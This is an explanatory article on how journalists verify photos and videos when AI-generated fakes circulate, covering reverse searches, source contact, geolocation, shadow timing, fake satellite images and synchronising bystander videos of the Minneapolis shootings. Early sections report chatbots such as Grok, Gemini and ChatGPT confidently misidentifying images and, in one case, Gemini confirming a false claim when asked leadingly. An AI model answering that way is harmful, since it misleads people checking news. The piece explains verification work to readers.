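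After a mass stabbing on a train near Huntingdon, England, on 1 November 2025, a generated image of a man lying injured in a carriage spread on social media. When the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact repeatedly searched for the image with Google Lens, the AI overviews variously described it as a scene from the attack, a still from a BBC report, a promotional picture for a television drama and a police training exercise (*Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train*, 2025). One overview linked to a BBC article that did not contain the image. Grok described the image as apparently genuine and consistent with eyewitness accounts, although the seats shown were wrong for the type of train in the attack.

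The four answers to that one picture are more informative together than any one alone, because someone who ran the search once would have seen a confident identification and had no reason to doubt it. In another case, BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found that Grok gave three conflicting origins for one video shared as footage of an attack on an Iranian school in 2026, including a Taliban attack in Pakistan in 2014. The wording of the question can also change the answer. WITNESS staff report in the Reuters Institute article that Gemini, Google's chatbot, correctly identified a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv when they asked neutrally, but said it showed the Los Angeles fires when they asked it to confirm that.

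From February 2026, Full Fact tested this more systematically by putting a neutral question about each claim it was checking to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models, just before publishing its own article. It counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Some models classified generated images as real, while Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. ChatGPT wrongly matched a video of a fire in Glasgow to an Israeli news outlet's post from a particular day in October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv as the location.

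OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact used the companies' developer interfaces rather than the consumer apps, and OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to posts rather than the images themselves. That objection is fair, since some errors may have come from the model not having the image. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But by then Full Fact's articles were online, and the trial had shown chatbots giving corrected answers that cited them. The retest therefore doesn't show how Gemini would have done on the first day, when a newsroom needs the answer.

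Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. Better models may well make fewer errors. Whatever the rate, the remedy is to treat the chatbot's answer as a tip, open the page it names and look for the picture.

### Reaching the person who filmed it

In 2012, according to Nieman Reports, the golden rule at the BBC's hub for amateur footage was to speak by phone to whoever had posted the material. Staff needed permission to use it anyway, and they found that genuine witnesses were usually eager to talk. Reuters (2026) still lists contacting the source among its critical steps. Its journalists find the person who took the video, confirm who they are and interview them if they can.

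A journalist can ask the person who shared a clip where they were standing, what they saw and what they filmed it with. Khan and colleagues note that when a journalist asks directly, people often admit they did not film the clip. This works well on people who shared something without much thought. A forger has prepared for the question, so it matters how hard each request would be for a forger to meet. The difficulty estimates below are rough judgements.

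| Request | What a genuine witness has to do | What a forger needs now |
|---|---|---|
| An account with a history | Nothing | An old account, or the patience to build one |
| A conversation | Remember the day | A consistent story and someone to tell it |
| The original file | Find it on the phone and send it | A few minutes with a metadata editor, and more skill to imitate one phone model's files closely |
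| Shots from just before and after | Send more from the same phone | Several more generated shots that agree with each other and with the place |
| A live video call from the place | Go back there and point the camera where the journalist asks | A helper on the spot, or a convincing real street generated live |

**Account history.** Journalists check an account's earlier posts and whether the same username appears on other platforms. An account's age is weak evidence, since the accounts in the network that spread the Evin clip were about two years old. A long run of ordinary posts from one town, with replies from people who seem to know the owner, is harder to fake than a creation date, but a patient operator can fake that too.

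*Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, July 2026), a Princeton University report based on a workshop with journalists and technologists, asks how a reporter can be confident that the person on a phone or Zoom call is who they say they are. It adds that AI can cheaply generate the website, domain history and organisational records that a reporter might use to check. To establish one fact, reporters therefore increasingly have to establish the facts it rests on, and a newsroom on deadline doesn't have time for that. A reporter can reduce the risk by reaching the person through somebody the newsroom already knows, rather than through the contact details that came with the clip.

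Storyful insists on getting the original file, and according to a GIJN guide, some videos may be nearly impossible to verify without it. Platforms usually strip metadata from uploaded clips, so a journalist can learn little from a copy on social media. But Khan and colleagues caution that anyone can easily modify an original's metadata.

Asking for the original file is still useful because people who only downloaded and reposted the clip don't have it. The request might have exposed the BBC's mistake over Houla. It is much less useful for telling a witness from a forger, who also has an original file and can write any date and coordinates into it. As with geolocation, a contradiction is therefore stronger evidence than a match. A file from the week before the event needs explaining, but the right date doesn't rule out a forgery.

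**Additional footage.** People who film a dramatic event usually film it more than once. Khan and colleagues recommend asking for additional images or footage to confirm that the person was there, and for years a hoaxer with one stolen clip could not provide any. Review of Journalism's *Newsroom Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* notes that AI can now generate sets of slightly different but consistent images, and show a scene in video from different angles. A forger who expects the request can therefore meet it.

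Unpredictable requests are harder for a forger to meet. A journalist can ask for whatever the phone recorded ten minutes earlier and two streets away, however dull. Every extra shot the forger makes has to match both the other shots and a real place that the journalist can look up.

Of these requests, a live video call from the scene is probably the hardest to fake, provided the journalist chooses where the camera points. It shows that the person is there now, which a forger could arrange through a friend in the neighbourhood, but it doesn't prove that the person filmed the clip.

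Nobody stands behind a security camera, so a reporter can instead ask the shop owner or building manager to show the recorder. Someone with real access to it can play the hours around the incident and the views from the other cameras. No one who could have done this ever came forward for the Evin clip.

### When nobody can answer

The Iranian authorities imposed a near-total internet shutdown from 28 February 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel. Connectivity fell to about 1% of ordinary levels (anlen and Alimardani, 2026, *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*). Most people inside the country could no longer meet any of the requests in the table. Any footage that got out was likely to pass through intermediaries, each of whom could lose the original file or change the story slightly.

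Contact can also endanger the uploader. BBC staff expected genuine witnesses to be eager to talk, but made an exception for activists in dictatorships, who have to stay anonymous to protect their lives. First Draft's scale puts an uploader who wants to remain anonymous near the bottom. That makes sense for a car crash in Manchester, where a real witness has little reason to hide. In Tehran, genuine witnesses and forgers both stay silent, so silence isn't evidence either way, and a newsroom that marks footage down for it will systematically discard true footage from the places where it matters most.

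The shutdown restricted Iranian state-affiliated media less than others, and they kept documenting damage from foreign strikes. On 1 March the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed victims of a strike in eastern Tehran for one such outlet. Many people online understandably distrusted the source and wrongly dismissed his pictures as AI-generated. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position. Both worked for the same wire service, so they were not wholly independent, but anlen and Alimardani treat the pictures as authentic and the evidence supports them.

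Before generated video, journalists without a source could sometimes rely on knowledge of the place and common sense. In April 2012 Barot sent an anonymous YouTube video that appeared to show Syrian soldiers burying a man alive to a Syrian colleague at BBC Monitoring, which follows foreign media. Within an hour the colleague replied that the accents and even the soldiers' sneakers were plausible, but wondered how the man's voice stayed so clear under the sand. Barot had noticed that too. He had also noticed that the video ended a few seconds after the man's head disappeared, about as long as someone could hold his breath. He warned the rest of the BBC that the hub had reservations.

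Local knowledge of accents and uniforms is as useful as ever. Barot's other clue relied on the fact that a man buried in sand for a staged video has to survive, which limits how long the scene can last. A forger who generates the video can make it as long as they like.

### How journalists divide the work

Most of the detailed research comes from Norway, and much of it from one team. Khan and colleagues studied Faktisk Verifiserbar's work from April to December 2022. For each case, Faktisk Verifiserbar's journalists kept a folder with the raw files, screenshots and coordinates, and wrote up what the clip showed, where and when. A second journalist then had to review and approve the write-up. The possible verdicts were verified, not verifiable, partially verified, false and misleading.

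The study is good evidence of how a careful team works, but it doesn't show how often the team is right, because it includes no error rate and mostly describes successes. Several authors came from Faktisk and other Norwegian news organisations. The study period also ended before realistic video generators became widely available, so a team today could have a harder job with the same one-day deadline.

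For *Convergent Epistemic Practices in Visual Fact-Checking*, Grut (2026) interviewed 13 people and observed the same team at work. He argues that the team brought methods from outside journalism, including those of open-source investigators, into Norwegian newsrooms. These methods introduced what he calls "substantiated verification", a graded assessment of what the evidence supports instead of a verdict of true or false. This suits generated media well because a newsroom can report that a clip matches a street and that nobody has spoken to the person who filmed it, without having to declare the clip true or false.

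Most journalists may not work like this. *The Relevance of Technology to Information Verification* (Samuelsen, Kalsnes and Steensen, 2025), a study of Norwegian journalism during a national election, builds on earlier research showing that journalists use and value new verification tools less than the industry's accounts suggest. The typical journalist seems to rate writing and interviewing above digital skills. That may be less of a handicap than it sounds, because contacting sources requires interviewing.

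The BBC's hub received about 3,000 contributions a day in 2012 and had 20 staff. Reuters (2026) describes its verification team as sorting through hundreds of photos and videos a day, of which it might publish a dozen. Journalists can't make a live call to every uploader at that scale, so they have to decide early which clips deserve the most time-consuming checks, and who posted a clip inevitably influences that decision.

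### Officials and established accounts

A clip still needs a source check when a minister, a general or a large broadcaster has posted it, even though it feels as if someone else has already done one. The Israeli foreign minister's post of the Evin clip is one example. Norway had a smaller case in 2022, when an image circulated that supposedly showed a Ukrainian soldier named Orest with a swastika carved into his back. Among those who shared it was Arne Bård Dalshaug, a retired lieutenant general. He often appears in the Norwegian media as an expert on the war, but his expertise didn't cover where the picture came from. Faktisk Verifiserbar ran a simple reverse image search and found the same image in earlier, unrelated contexts.

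Review of Journalism reports that the Canadian broadcaster CBC had to correct itself after airing AI-generated aerial footage of Hurricane Melissa.

Officials are sometimes right, as Governor Newsom was when people wrongly doubted his photos of the sleeping troops. But journalists had better evidence than his account, because the Chronicle had published the photos and attributed them to an unnamed source directly involved in the deployment.

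The most trustworthy official accounts are those that publish their own recordings. While the fake view of Hurricane Polo was circulating, real footage was available from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which flies research aircraft into hurricanes. Its post named the aircraft, the day of the flight and the officer who filmed the video, so a journalist could call the agency and ask for him.

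Even then, officials may have an interest in the story. In early 2026, members of the Trump administration made claims about two fatal shootings in Minneapolis during its immigration crackdown. Minnesota Star Tribune journalists went through bystanders' videos frame by frame, and Poynter reports that the footage directly contradicted the officials' claims about both killings.

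## Matching the place and the time

If journalists can't reach the person who filmed a clip, they may still be able to tell from the footage where and when it was filmed. Geolocation can establish the place, and chronolocation the date and hour. Both depend on maps and pictures of the place, and a forger can now feed many of the same pictures to an AI model.

### From a street sign to coordinates

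Investigators usually start with anything they can read. A shop name, a phone number or the language on a sign can narrow the search to one city. If nothing is legible, they look at the skyline or the terrain. A ridge has a different outline from each side, so matching it also shows roughly which way the camera was facing.

The next step is to compare small details such as storefronts, road markings and utility poles, for which Poynter recommends Google Street View. Poynter also suggests a tool from Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, that searches OpenStreetMap for features near each other, such as a church, a bridge and a gas station. Investigators can then use satellite images to see how the buildings, trees and tracks are positioned relative to each other and work out where the camera stood.

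In practice the order varies, and the time of day sometimes helps to find the place. Citizen Evidence Lab's *How to Crack Complex Geolocation Challenges* (2021) describes how Amnesty International located videos of a massacre in Ethiopia's Tigray region. The videos showed soldiers with their prisoners at the edge of an escarpment. Amnesty had narrowed the search to an area near the town of Mahibere Dego, but that area had many escarpments.

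The shadows in the videos were much longer than the people, so the sun was low, which meant early morning or late afternoon. It had to be late afternoon, because the later shootings took place at dusk. The sun was therefore in the west, and the shadows ran roughly from south-west to north-east. The investigators used that direction to rule out the cliff edges that faced the wrong way, and they found a likely spot among the rest.

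### Telling the time from a shadow

Suppose a 2-metre post casts a 1.5-metre shadow on level ground. The height of the sun above the horizon, *h*, follows from the two lengths:

tan *h* = 2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33, so *h* ≈ 53°

On any one day the sun climbs through 53 degrees once in the morning and sinks through it once in the afternoon, if it gets that high at all. The times depend on the latitude (φ) and on the sun's declination (δ), which is its angle north or south of the equator on that date:

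sin *h* = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos *H*

*H* is the time before or after solar noon, when the sun is highest, expressed as an angle at 15 degrees an hour. At 40 degrees north, about the latitude of Madrid, the equation for 21 June is 0.80 = 0.256 + 0.703 cos *H*. *H* is therefore about 39 degrees, or 2 hours and 37 minutes before or after solar noon.

The direction of the shadow picks one of the two times. In this example it points slightly north of west in the morning and slightly north of east in the afternoon, so an investigator who knows which way the street runs can tell them apart. The website SunCalc does the sums and converts the result to clock time. (The conversion matters. In summer Madrid's solar noon falls after 2 p.m.)

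Modest errors have little effect on the estimate. If the ground actually slopes away from the post by five degrees, the estimate in this example is off by about ten minutes. Judging a shadow's length from a blurry frame shot at an angle is usually the bigger problem.

The same shadow can rule out a date even when the hour is unknown. At Madrid's latitude the sun never reaches 53 degrees between mid-September and late March, so a clip with this shadow can't have been filmed there in January.

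Weather records give a coarser check. Dry streets are suspicious if the nearest weather station recorded hours of rain, but a sunny afternoon fits many days. Leaves and snow narrow down the season. Dated changes to the place are often the most useful evidence, and the old satellite images in Google Earth Pro can help find them. For example, a clip that shows a new wall must have been filmed after the last image without it.

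### "Anatomy of a Killing"

The best-known success of these methods involved a video that spread in July 2018. According to the BBC's *Cameroon*, it shows soldiers leading away two women and two young children at gunpoint, blindfolding them, forcing them to the ground and shooting them 22 times. Cameroon's government dismissed the video as "fake news". The communication minister said its "sincerity can be easily questioned", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *A master class in how to verify a video using digital tools*. Some people thought the killings had happened in Mali.

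BBC Africa Eye, an investigations team, worked on the video with independent analysts it had met online and published "Anatomy of a Killing" that September. El Plural's *Anatomía de asesinato* reproduces the thread in which the BBC explained its reasoning.

The first 40 seconds of the video show a mountain range with a distinctive profile. A Cameroonian source told the team where to look, and the analysts found the same ridge line on Google Earth. This match placed the scene on a dirt road outside Zelevet, a town in the far north of Cameroon near the Nigerian border. The analysts then matched tracks, buildings and individual trees in the video to satellite images.

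For the date they used three kinds of evidence:

- A building in the video has walls around it that were missing from a satellite image of November 2014, and by February 2016 the building was gone.
- A footpath just visible in the video appears on satellite images only between January and April, so early 2015 was the likely time.
- The soldiers' shadows gave the height and direction of the sun, and narrowed the date to between 20 March and 5 April 2015.

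The shadows could indicate the date because the sun's height and direction together give its declination. But the sun passes through each declination twice a year, once on its way north and once on its way south. The same shadows would also have fitted a fortnight in September, which the team needed the footpath to rule out. The BBC was also lucky with the season, because near an equinox the declination changes by about 0.4 degrees a day, so an uncertainty of six degrees leaves a range of about 16 days. Around midsummer, the same uncertainty would have left about two months.

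In 2018 nobody had to consider whether a computer had generated the road, the ridge and the footpath. The realistic alternatives were that someone had filmed the killings in another country or had staged them. The ridge ruled out Mali. To stage the scene, a hoaxer would have needed actors in uniform on that road in early 2015, a few hundred metres from an army outpost. The team also identified men in the video whose names resembled those on the government's list of soldiers under investigation.

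### From a match to a camera

Written out, the usual argument from a location match has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The scene in the clip matches a real place.
2. Only a camera at that place could have produced the match.
3. So a camera recorded the clip there.

Investigators put nearly all their work into the first premise. Before generated video, the second was so reliable that hardly anyone stated it. Its reliability now depends on what the forger gives the model.

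Image generators do badly at depicting a specific place from a description in words. *GeoFidelity-Bench* (Tan, 2026) tested six generators on 112 named stretches of street in 25 cities, giving each generator the names of the street, neighbourhood and city. Software then compared each image with real photos of that stretch and of up to four others, two of them usually in the same city. The generated images most resembled the right stretch 40% of the time, against 86% for real photos that Tan had held back for comparison.

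Even the 40% overstates how well the generators depict a particular street. When Tan deliberately gave them the wrong street name in the right city, their images still matched the original target 37% of the time, because they had mostly learned what the city looks like. Adding GPS coordinates to the prompt made almost no difference. When the prompt gave only a city name, the images often had the right vegetation and street width but the wrong kerbs, lane markings and pole positions, which are the details a geolocator compares.

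All six generators are open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, so current commercial models may do better. The bigger limitation is that a competent forger wouldn't rely on a street name.

When a forger generates video from a real photo, the second premise is false. A camera was once there, but it took a still picture, perhaps years earlier, and never recorded the event in the clip. This is why the gate at Evin matched. A forger can also move the simulated camera through the scene. Starling Lab (2026), a Stanford project, calls turning a flat image into a convincing scene that a user can move through "a commodity available to anyone with a credit card". But the surroundings may then come out wrong, as they did when Veo started from Westminster Bridge.

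When someone has replaced part of a picture by inpainting, as with the altered arrest photo from Minneapolis, the conclusion about place and time is true of most of the picture but doesn't cover the replaced part.

Generating video from map imagery removes some of the protection against fakes that a moving camera used to give. CityRAG, a research system that generates drives through real streets from Street View, followed the real layout much more closely than its rivals. Chou and colleagues compared roads, buildings, poles and signs in the generated and real videos, on a scale where identical features score 1. CityRAG averaged 0.61 over 100 test scenes, and the best alternative averaged 0.37.

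CityRAG scored low on measures that compare pictures pixel by pixel. Chou and colleagues attribute this partly to small shifts of the virtual camera and partly to plausible but invented geometry. Only the invented geometry, such as a window that doesn't exist, would matter to a geolocator. The scores don't separate the two causes or show how often an experienced investigator would accept the result. Tentatively, a CityRAG clip seems more likely to pass a quick check against Street View than a window-by-window comparison.

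Google's *Three new ways to build with real-world imagery and AI* (2026) introduced a related product, Maps Imagery Grounding, in April as a private preview for places in the United States. A film studio, for example, can ask for a spaceship over the Washington Square Arch in New York, get an image based on Street View, and animate it with the video model Veo. Google uses the same technology in Project Genie. In May the director of Google Maps acknowledged that Genie couldn't yet reconstruct a street faithfully, according to TechCrunch's *Google’s Genie world model can now simulate real streets with Street View* (2026). A Google researcher estimated that world models like Genie were six to 12 months behind ordinary video models, and more than six months have passed since then.

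### Fake satellite images

The first premise depends on reference images, which people have also started to fake. Jake Godin of Bellingcat told NPR (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026) that satellite images had been "kind of a safe bet" because they were hard to fake and usually came from companies or institutions.

On 30 July 2026 Google added a button to Google Earth that generated an overhead image of any spot from a typed description. NPR easily made pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of a flooded US Capitol complex. Henk van Ess's requests included a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater beside a hospital in Gaza, and the tool blocked none of them. In *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists put a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one. Google withdrew the feature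 after a day.

Google Earth itself remained usable as a reference, though the critics were right about the potential for abuse. Users could save the images only in their own projects, according to Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, and Google told Axios that other people didn't see them in the main map (*Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*, 2026). Screenshots were the problem. Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy* pointed out that the visible watermark was easy to crop out. When van Ess posted a screen recording of his fakes, a popular detector gave it a 0.8% likelihood of being AI-generated.

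In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the Tehran Times posted "before" and "after" pictures of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) found that the "before" picture was a Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain from February 2025. The "after" picture was an AI-altered version of it. Chopra's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* reported that a row of cars stood in exactly the same positions in both. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026) also reported that the "after" picture contained buildings missing from the "before" one.

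Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, and genuine satellite images showed damage there. The fake again illustrated a real event, but with the wrong country and details.

These pictures fooled people directly. None of the outlets describes a newsroom that verified a video against a fake satellite image, but a forger could make both the video of a burning radar and a matching overhead picture of the wreck. Newsrooms can guard against this by getting reference images from the company that took them, and preferably also from a second company. When pictures of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger spread, the satellite company Vantor could show from its own images that they were fake.

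That remedy is weakest in wartime. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the satellite company Planet withheld its Middle East images in the spring of 2026 at the Trump administration's request, and DW says many other providers also restricted access. Investigators could still geolocate clips using older images, which show where the buildings stood, but checking the damage in a clip was much harder.

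### Asking a chatbot where and when

Chatbots are quite good at recognising places. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes a trial from August 2025 in which the group gave 20 of its staff's holiday photos to 24 models and scored the answers from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode did best and was the only model to identify Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, as the location of a beach hotel with a Ferris wheel behind it. Most older models had named the right country but not the town, and many chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. Two versions of GPT-5 chose France. Most of the models made something up at some point.

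Newer models have since replaced these, so the ranking is out of date. The test also used only real photos to measure whether a model can find a place. A model that does this well will also find the place that a good fake imitates.

WITNESS staff tested that other problem with pictures they had generated or altered themselves, and describe the results in the Reuters Institute article:

| Picture | What the chatbot did | Where the reasoning failed |
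|---|---|---|
| Generated security-camera video labelled as the Gaza border | ChatGPT suggested two real crossings, Erez and Kerem Shalom | The scene matched no real place |
| Generated security-camera image of Times Square | ChatGPT and Gemini called it genuine and listed landmarks | The place was right, but no camera had been there |
| Altered photo of a supermarket in Kut, Iraq, stamped 15 October 2025, 10:45 a.m. | Gemini found that the shadows and street activity fitted the time | The building had burned down that July |

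The Times Square answer is the most instructive because the chatbots got the location right. The billboard and staircase they named are in Times Square. But they wrongly treated this as proof that the picture was real, a mistake human investigators can also make.

In the Kut test, WITNESS had taken a photo of the burned-out supermarket, used AI to make the building look intact and added the time stamp. Gemini mentioned the fire only when someone asked whether the photo showed the building as it looked now. It had checked the shadows against the added time stamp, which at best shows that WITNESS chose a plausible time. A journalist who searched for the supermarket's name would have found the fire in seconds.

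These are only a few examples, and WITNESS notes that later runs of a similar test gave better answers. But a larger experiment, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, fits the pattern. The models tested were better at finding a photo's location than its date, and when they got the location wrong, they often got the date wrong too. Here too, a chatbot's answer is only a tip that needs verifying.

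### The Kerch bridge, and what a mismatch proves

On 16 November 2026, Ukrainian drones attacked the Kerch Strait bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea. That day, an Instagram account called suetanews posted a video that appeared to show a broken road surface and a deformed arch. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video From 'SUETA' Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) found an invisible Google watermark in the video, and a detector rated it 99.8% likely to be AI-generated.

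The video had errors that were visible without special software. Lead Stories compared it with an Associated Press photo of the bridge. In the video, the railway bridge beside the road bridge had a different structure and seemed to be built for cars. The damage also changed from one shot to the next.

A second wave of attacks hit the bridge the following night, and news reports then appeared to show that the road bridge had collapsed completely. The video was still fake. If Lead Stories had relied on comparing the damage in the video with photos from 17 November, the comparison would have been worthless, because the bridge had since changed. The mismatch between railway and road was still valid evidence, because a railway bridge could not have become a road overnight.

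Confirming a clip by its location is harder than refuting it, because the investigator has to rule out every other way of producing the match, and AI models keep adding ways. An investigator can refute a clip just by showing that the real place couldn't have looked like that at the time. Better models will make such mismatches rarer but no less conclusive.

Investigators can still misread a mismatch. Street View images may be years old, a shop may have new owners, people sometimes mirror a video before they repost it, and wide-angle lenses bend straight lines. Investigators should therefore compare features that don't change quickly and use reference pictures taken close to the claimed date, as DW did with some of its pictures for the shrubs at Evin.

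A mismatch also doesn't show that AI made the footage, since a genuine video of some other bridge would have failed the railway test too. In the Kerch case, the evidence of a generator came from the watermark and the changing damage.

### Details a forger can't look up

Some matches are still strong evidence. If scaffolding went up on a street last week and no picture of it is online, a forger working from Street View will generate the street without it. A clip that shows the right scaffolding on the right building probably came from somebody who had been there.

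A better video model doesn't solve this problem for the forger, because it can't reproduce a detail that the forger hasn't seen and that isn't in its training data. The advantage ends once a genuine photo of the scaffolding is online, because anyone can then animate it. After a major attack on a busy street, such a photo may be online within minutes, but a new shop sign on a quiet street that map companies rarely photograph could remain useful for months.

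The newsroom also has to know about the detail, and it can't learn it from public pictures. It needs a correspondent nearby, a resident it trusts or photos it hasn't published. This is a practical reason to agree with WITNESS staff, who argue in the Reuters Institute article that people with local knowledge should lead such investigations. In a city under an internet shutdown, the newsroom may know no more than the forger about last week's scaffolding.

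Newsrooms can partly get around this by saving the clip at once and recording when it appeared. Suppose a video posted at noon shows a crater beside a particular bus stop, and the first independent picture of the crater comes out at four. Whoever posted the video can't have copied that picture. They might have guessed, but the more specific the details, the less plausible that is. The Borhan Street clip came out too late to pass this test.

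A forger who lives nearby can still pass these checks. They can photograph the street in the morning and have a model add an explosion a few hours later. The scaffolding, weather and shadows would all be right for that place and day, because only the explosion would be fake.

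## Comparing independent recordings of the same event

If a forger adds an explosion to real footage of a street, other people's recordings of the same place and minute will show no explosion. Recordings that do show one, at the right moment and from the right angle, help confirm that it happened, which can't be done by checking the clip against a map or examining its shadows.

A second recording corroborates a clip when both contain details that a forger couldn't have taken from the news, such as one man in a crowd raising his left arm just before a bang. Confirming that the event happened is easier, but it doesn't authenticate the clip, since the Evin clip was false even though the strike was real.

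### Lining up the clips

Investigators usually start by aligning the sound. Amanda Anderson, a video journalist at the Minnesota Star Tribune, put clips of a shooting on an editing timeline and lined up the gunshot spikes in their waveforms, Poynter reports. Car horns and shouts can serve the same purpose.

Sound reaches distant cameras late, though, because it travels at about 330 metres a second in cold air. One video of the killing of Renee Good, discussed below, was filmed from roughly 200 feet (60 metres) down the road, according to Quillette (2026). At that distance, the sound of a gunshot arrives about 0.18 seconds after the image, a delay of five or six frames in ordinary video. Investigators therefore also check the alignment against movements visible in both clips, such as a car door opening.

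Lining up clips gives only their relative times. To find the actual times, investigators need something with a known time, such as a police radio call. Aronson, Cole and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstructing Human Rights Violations Using Large Eyewitness Video Collections*, describe a platform that partly automates the work and needs no metadata. They built it around several hundred videos of clashes in Kyiv on 20 February 2014, when security forces fatally shot 47 civilians on one street between 9 a.m. and 12:30 p.m.

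The next step is to locate each camera on a map. Landmarks give a rough position, and perspective can refine it. How a building's edges converge in a picture depends on the camera's position and focal length, so software can work out both from the picture. Citizen Evidence Lab's *Case Study* (2023) explains how Amnesty International's investigators did this with photos of the Mariupol theatre that Russian forces bombed in 2022.

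Once an investigator has placed two cameras on a map, they can draw a line from each towards the same person, who stood where the lines cross. A third camera then has to show that person in the right direction and at the right size, or not at all if a van blocked the view. If it doesn't, one of the clips is wrong or the investigator has misplaced a camera.

### Why a set is harder to fake than one clip

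A forger who makes clips one at a time has to get every pair to agree, and the number of pairs rises from one with two clips to 15 with six. Each pair has to match in geometry, timing and trivial details, such as which car door is open or who slips on the ice.

People who film an event tend to film each other. If a woman in one clip is holding up a phone, she is probably recording too, and her footage should show the scene from where she stood.

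Agreement between clips is stronger evidence when the clips are independent. Suppose that a genuine clip always fits the reconstructed scene and a fake fits one time in ten (these numbers are invented). A fit is then 10 times as likely from a genuine clip as from a fake. If three unconnected people each made a fake, all three would fit one time in 1,000, so three fits would be 1,000 times as likely from genuine clips as from fakes. But if one team made all three fakes from the same model of the scene, they would fit or fail together, and three fits would be only 10 times as likely from genuine clips.

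A newsroom often can't tell which situation it is in. The last column below assumes that a single team made 5% of fake sets.

| Recordings that fit | Weight if the makers are always unconnected | Weight if one team made 5% of fake sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 170 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | about 200 |

In the last column, the weight never rises above 200, however many clips there are, because the newsroom can't rule out that a single team made them all. If journalists contact the people who filmed and bring that 5% down to 0.5%, the weight of six recordings rises to about 2,000. Once a newsroom has six recordings, phoning one of the people who filmed adds much more weight than a seventh clip.

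### Renee Good

On 7 January 2026 Jonathan Ross, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent, shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her SUV on Portland Avenue in Minneapolis. President Trump wrote that she had run Ross over "violently, willfully and viciously". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security secretary, called this an act of domestic terrorism.

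Reuters' *New video of Renee Good's fatal encounter with ICE agent in Minneapolis* puts four videos on one timeline. Good reversed, turned her wheel to the right and moved forward. Ross, the agent, fired three shots, the first through the windshield and the other two into the driver's side as the car passed him. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *How a 40-second encounter led an ICE agent to shoot and kill* (2026) adds eyewitness interviews and protesters' message logs. Its reporters found nothing in the footage suggesting that Good had run Ross over.

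One of the four videos came from Ross, who filmed on his phone as he walked around the car. The website Alpha News published it two days after the shooting, and the White House shared it. Near the end there is a thud and the camera swings up to the sky, as if the car had knocked him down. The New York Times synchronised the phone video with footage from other angles. In a television interview transcribed in GoTranscript's *NYT Video Sync Reframes Moments Before Renee Good Shooting*, a Times reporter explained that Ross was still standing at that moment and that the hand holding his phone had hit the front of the car.

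The clips corroborate each other very well. A bystander's video shows a man with a phone, and the phone's recording fits his position. The thud makes sense only with the other angle. The recordings also came from people on opposite sides of the dispute, who had no reason to cooperate on a fake. Someone could in theory have made the phone video fit the street videos, which had been online since the day of the shooting. Nobody could have made the earliest street videos fit the phone video, because it was still unpublished when they appeared.

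The footage didn't settle whether the car hit Ross. The Star Tribune couldn't tell whether he stepped back or the car pushed him, and Human Rights Watch (2026) found its four videos inconclusive on contact. After the first Times analysis, the conservative site Hot Air objected, fairly, that a car can hit someone without running him over (*NY Times Takes Another Try at Analyzing the Shooting Video*, 2026). The later Times analysis showed the car touching Ross's hand while his legs stayed clear of its path.

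News organisations also interpret the first shot differently. The Star Tribune says Ross was in front of the car when he fired, while Reuters says the car was already moving past him. The timing is hard to establish partly because of the frame rate. At 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 3 metres a second, about 7 miles an hour, moves 10 centimetres between frames. Some of these videos are also grainy. The Times could not establish the path of each bullet from the footage.

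The Star Tribune's team debated whether to report that Ross had left the scene. The claim looked safe, as they had recognised his haircut across several videos, but they left it out because they had lost sight of him for a few frames between clips.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said Ross's video corroborated its account that Good had used her car as a weapon. By then, both sides were relying on the recordings and arguing about what they showed.

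### Alex Pretti

On 24 January, also in Minneapolis, federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive-care nurse. Two and a half hours later DHS posted that he had "approached" officers with a handgun and "violently resisted" when they tried to disarm him. Noem said he had been brandishing the weapon.

Journalists had more footage this time. The Times used six bystander videos of the shooting and about a dozen more of what happened before and after (Scheffler, 2026, *How We Determined That Minneapolis Videos Contradicted Federal Officials*). ABC News built its first timeline from five videos (Vinick, Looft and colleagues, 2026, *A minute-by-minute timeline of the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti*) and a later one from six.

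FactCheck.org's *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* (2026) compares the official claims with the video analyses. Pretti was holding a phone and appeared to be recording. Agents pepper-sprayed him and forced him to the ground. About eight seconds after they had pinned him, some of them yelled that he had a gun. An agent took a gun from Pretti's waistband. The Washington Post timed the first shot at less than a second after that agent emerged from the group with the gun. None of the analyses found Pretti holding the gun or threatening anyone with it.

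For the first couple of hours, journalists at the Wall Street Journal had mainly footage from across the street, which showed the officers' backs. Brenna T. Smith of the Journal says in Storybench's *How an open-source investigation by the Wall Street Journal* that a video then came in from Stella Carson, the bystander who had stood closest and filmed from a direct angle. Several clips can agree because they all miss the same thing, so Carson's video was more useful than another from across the street would have been.

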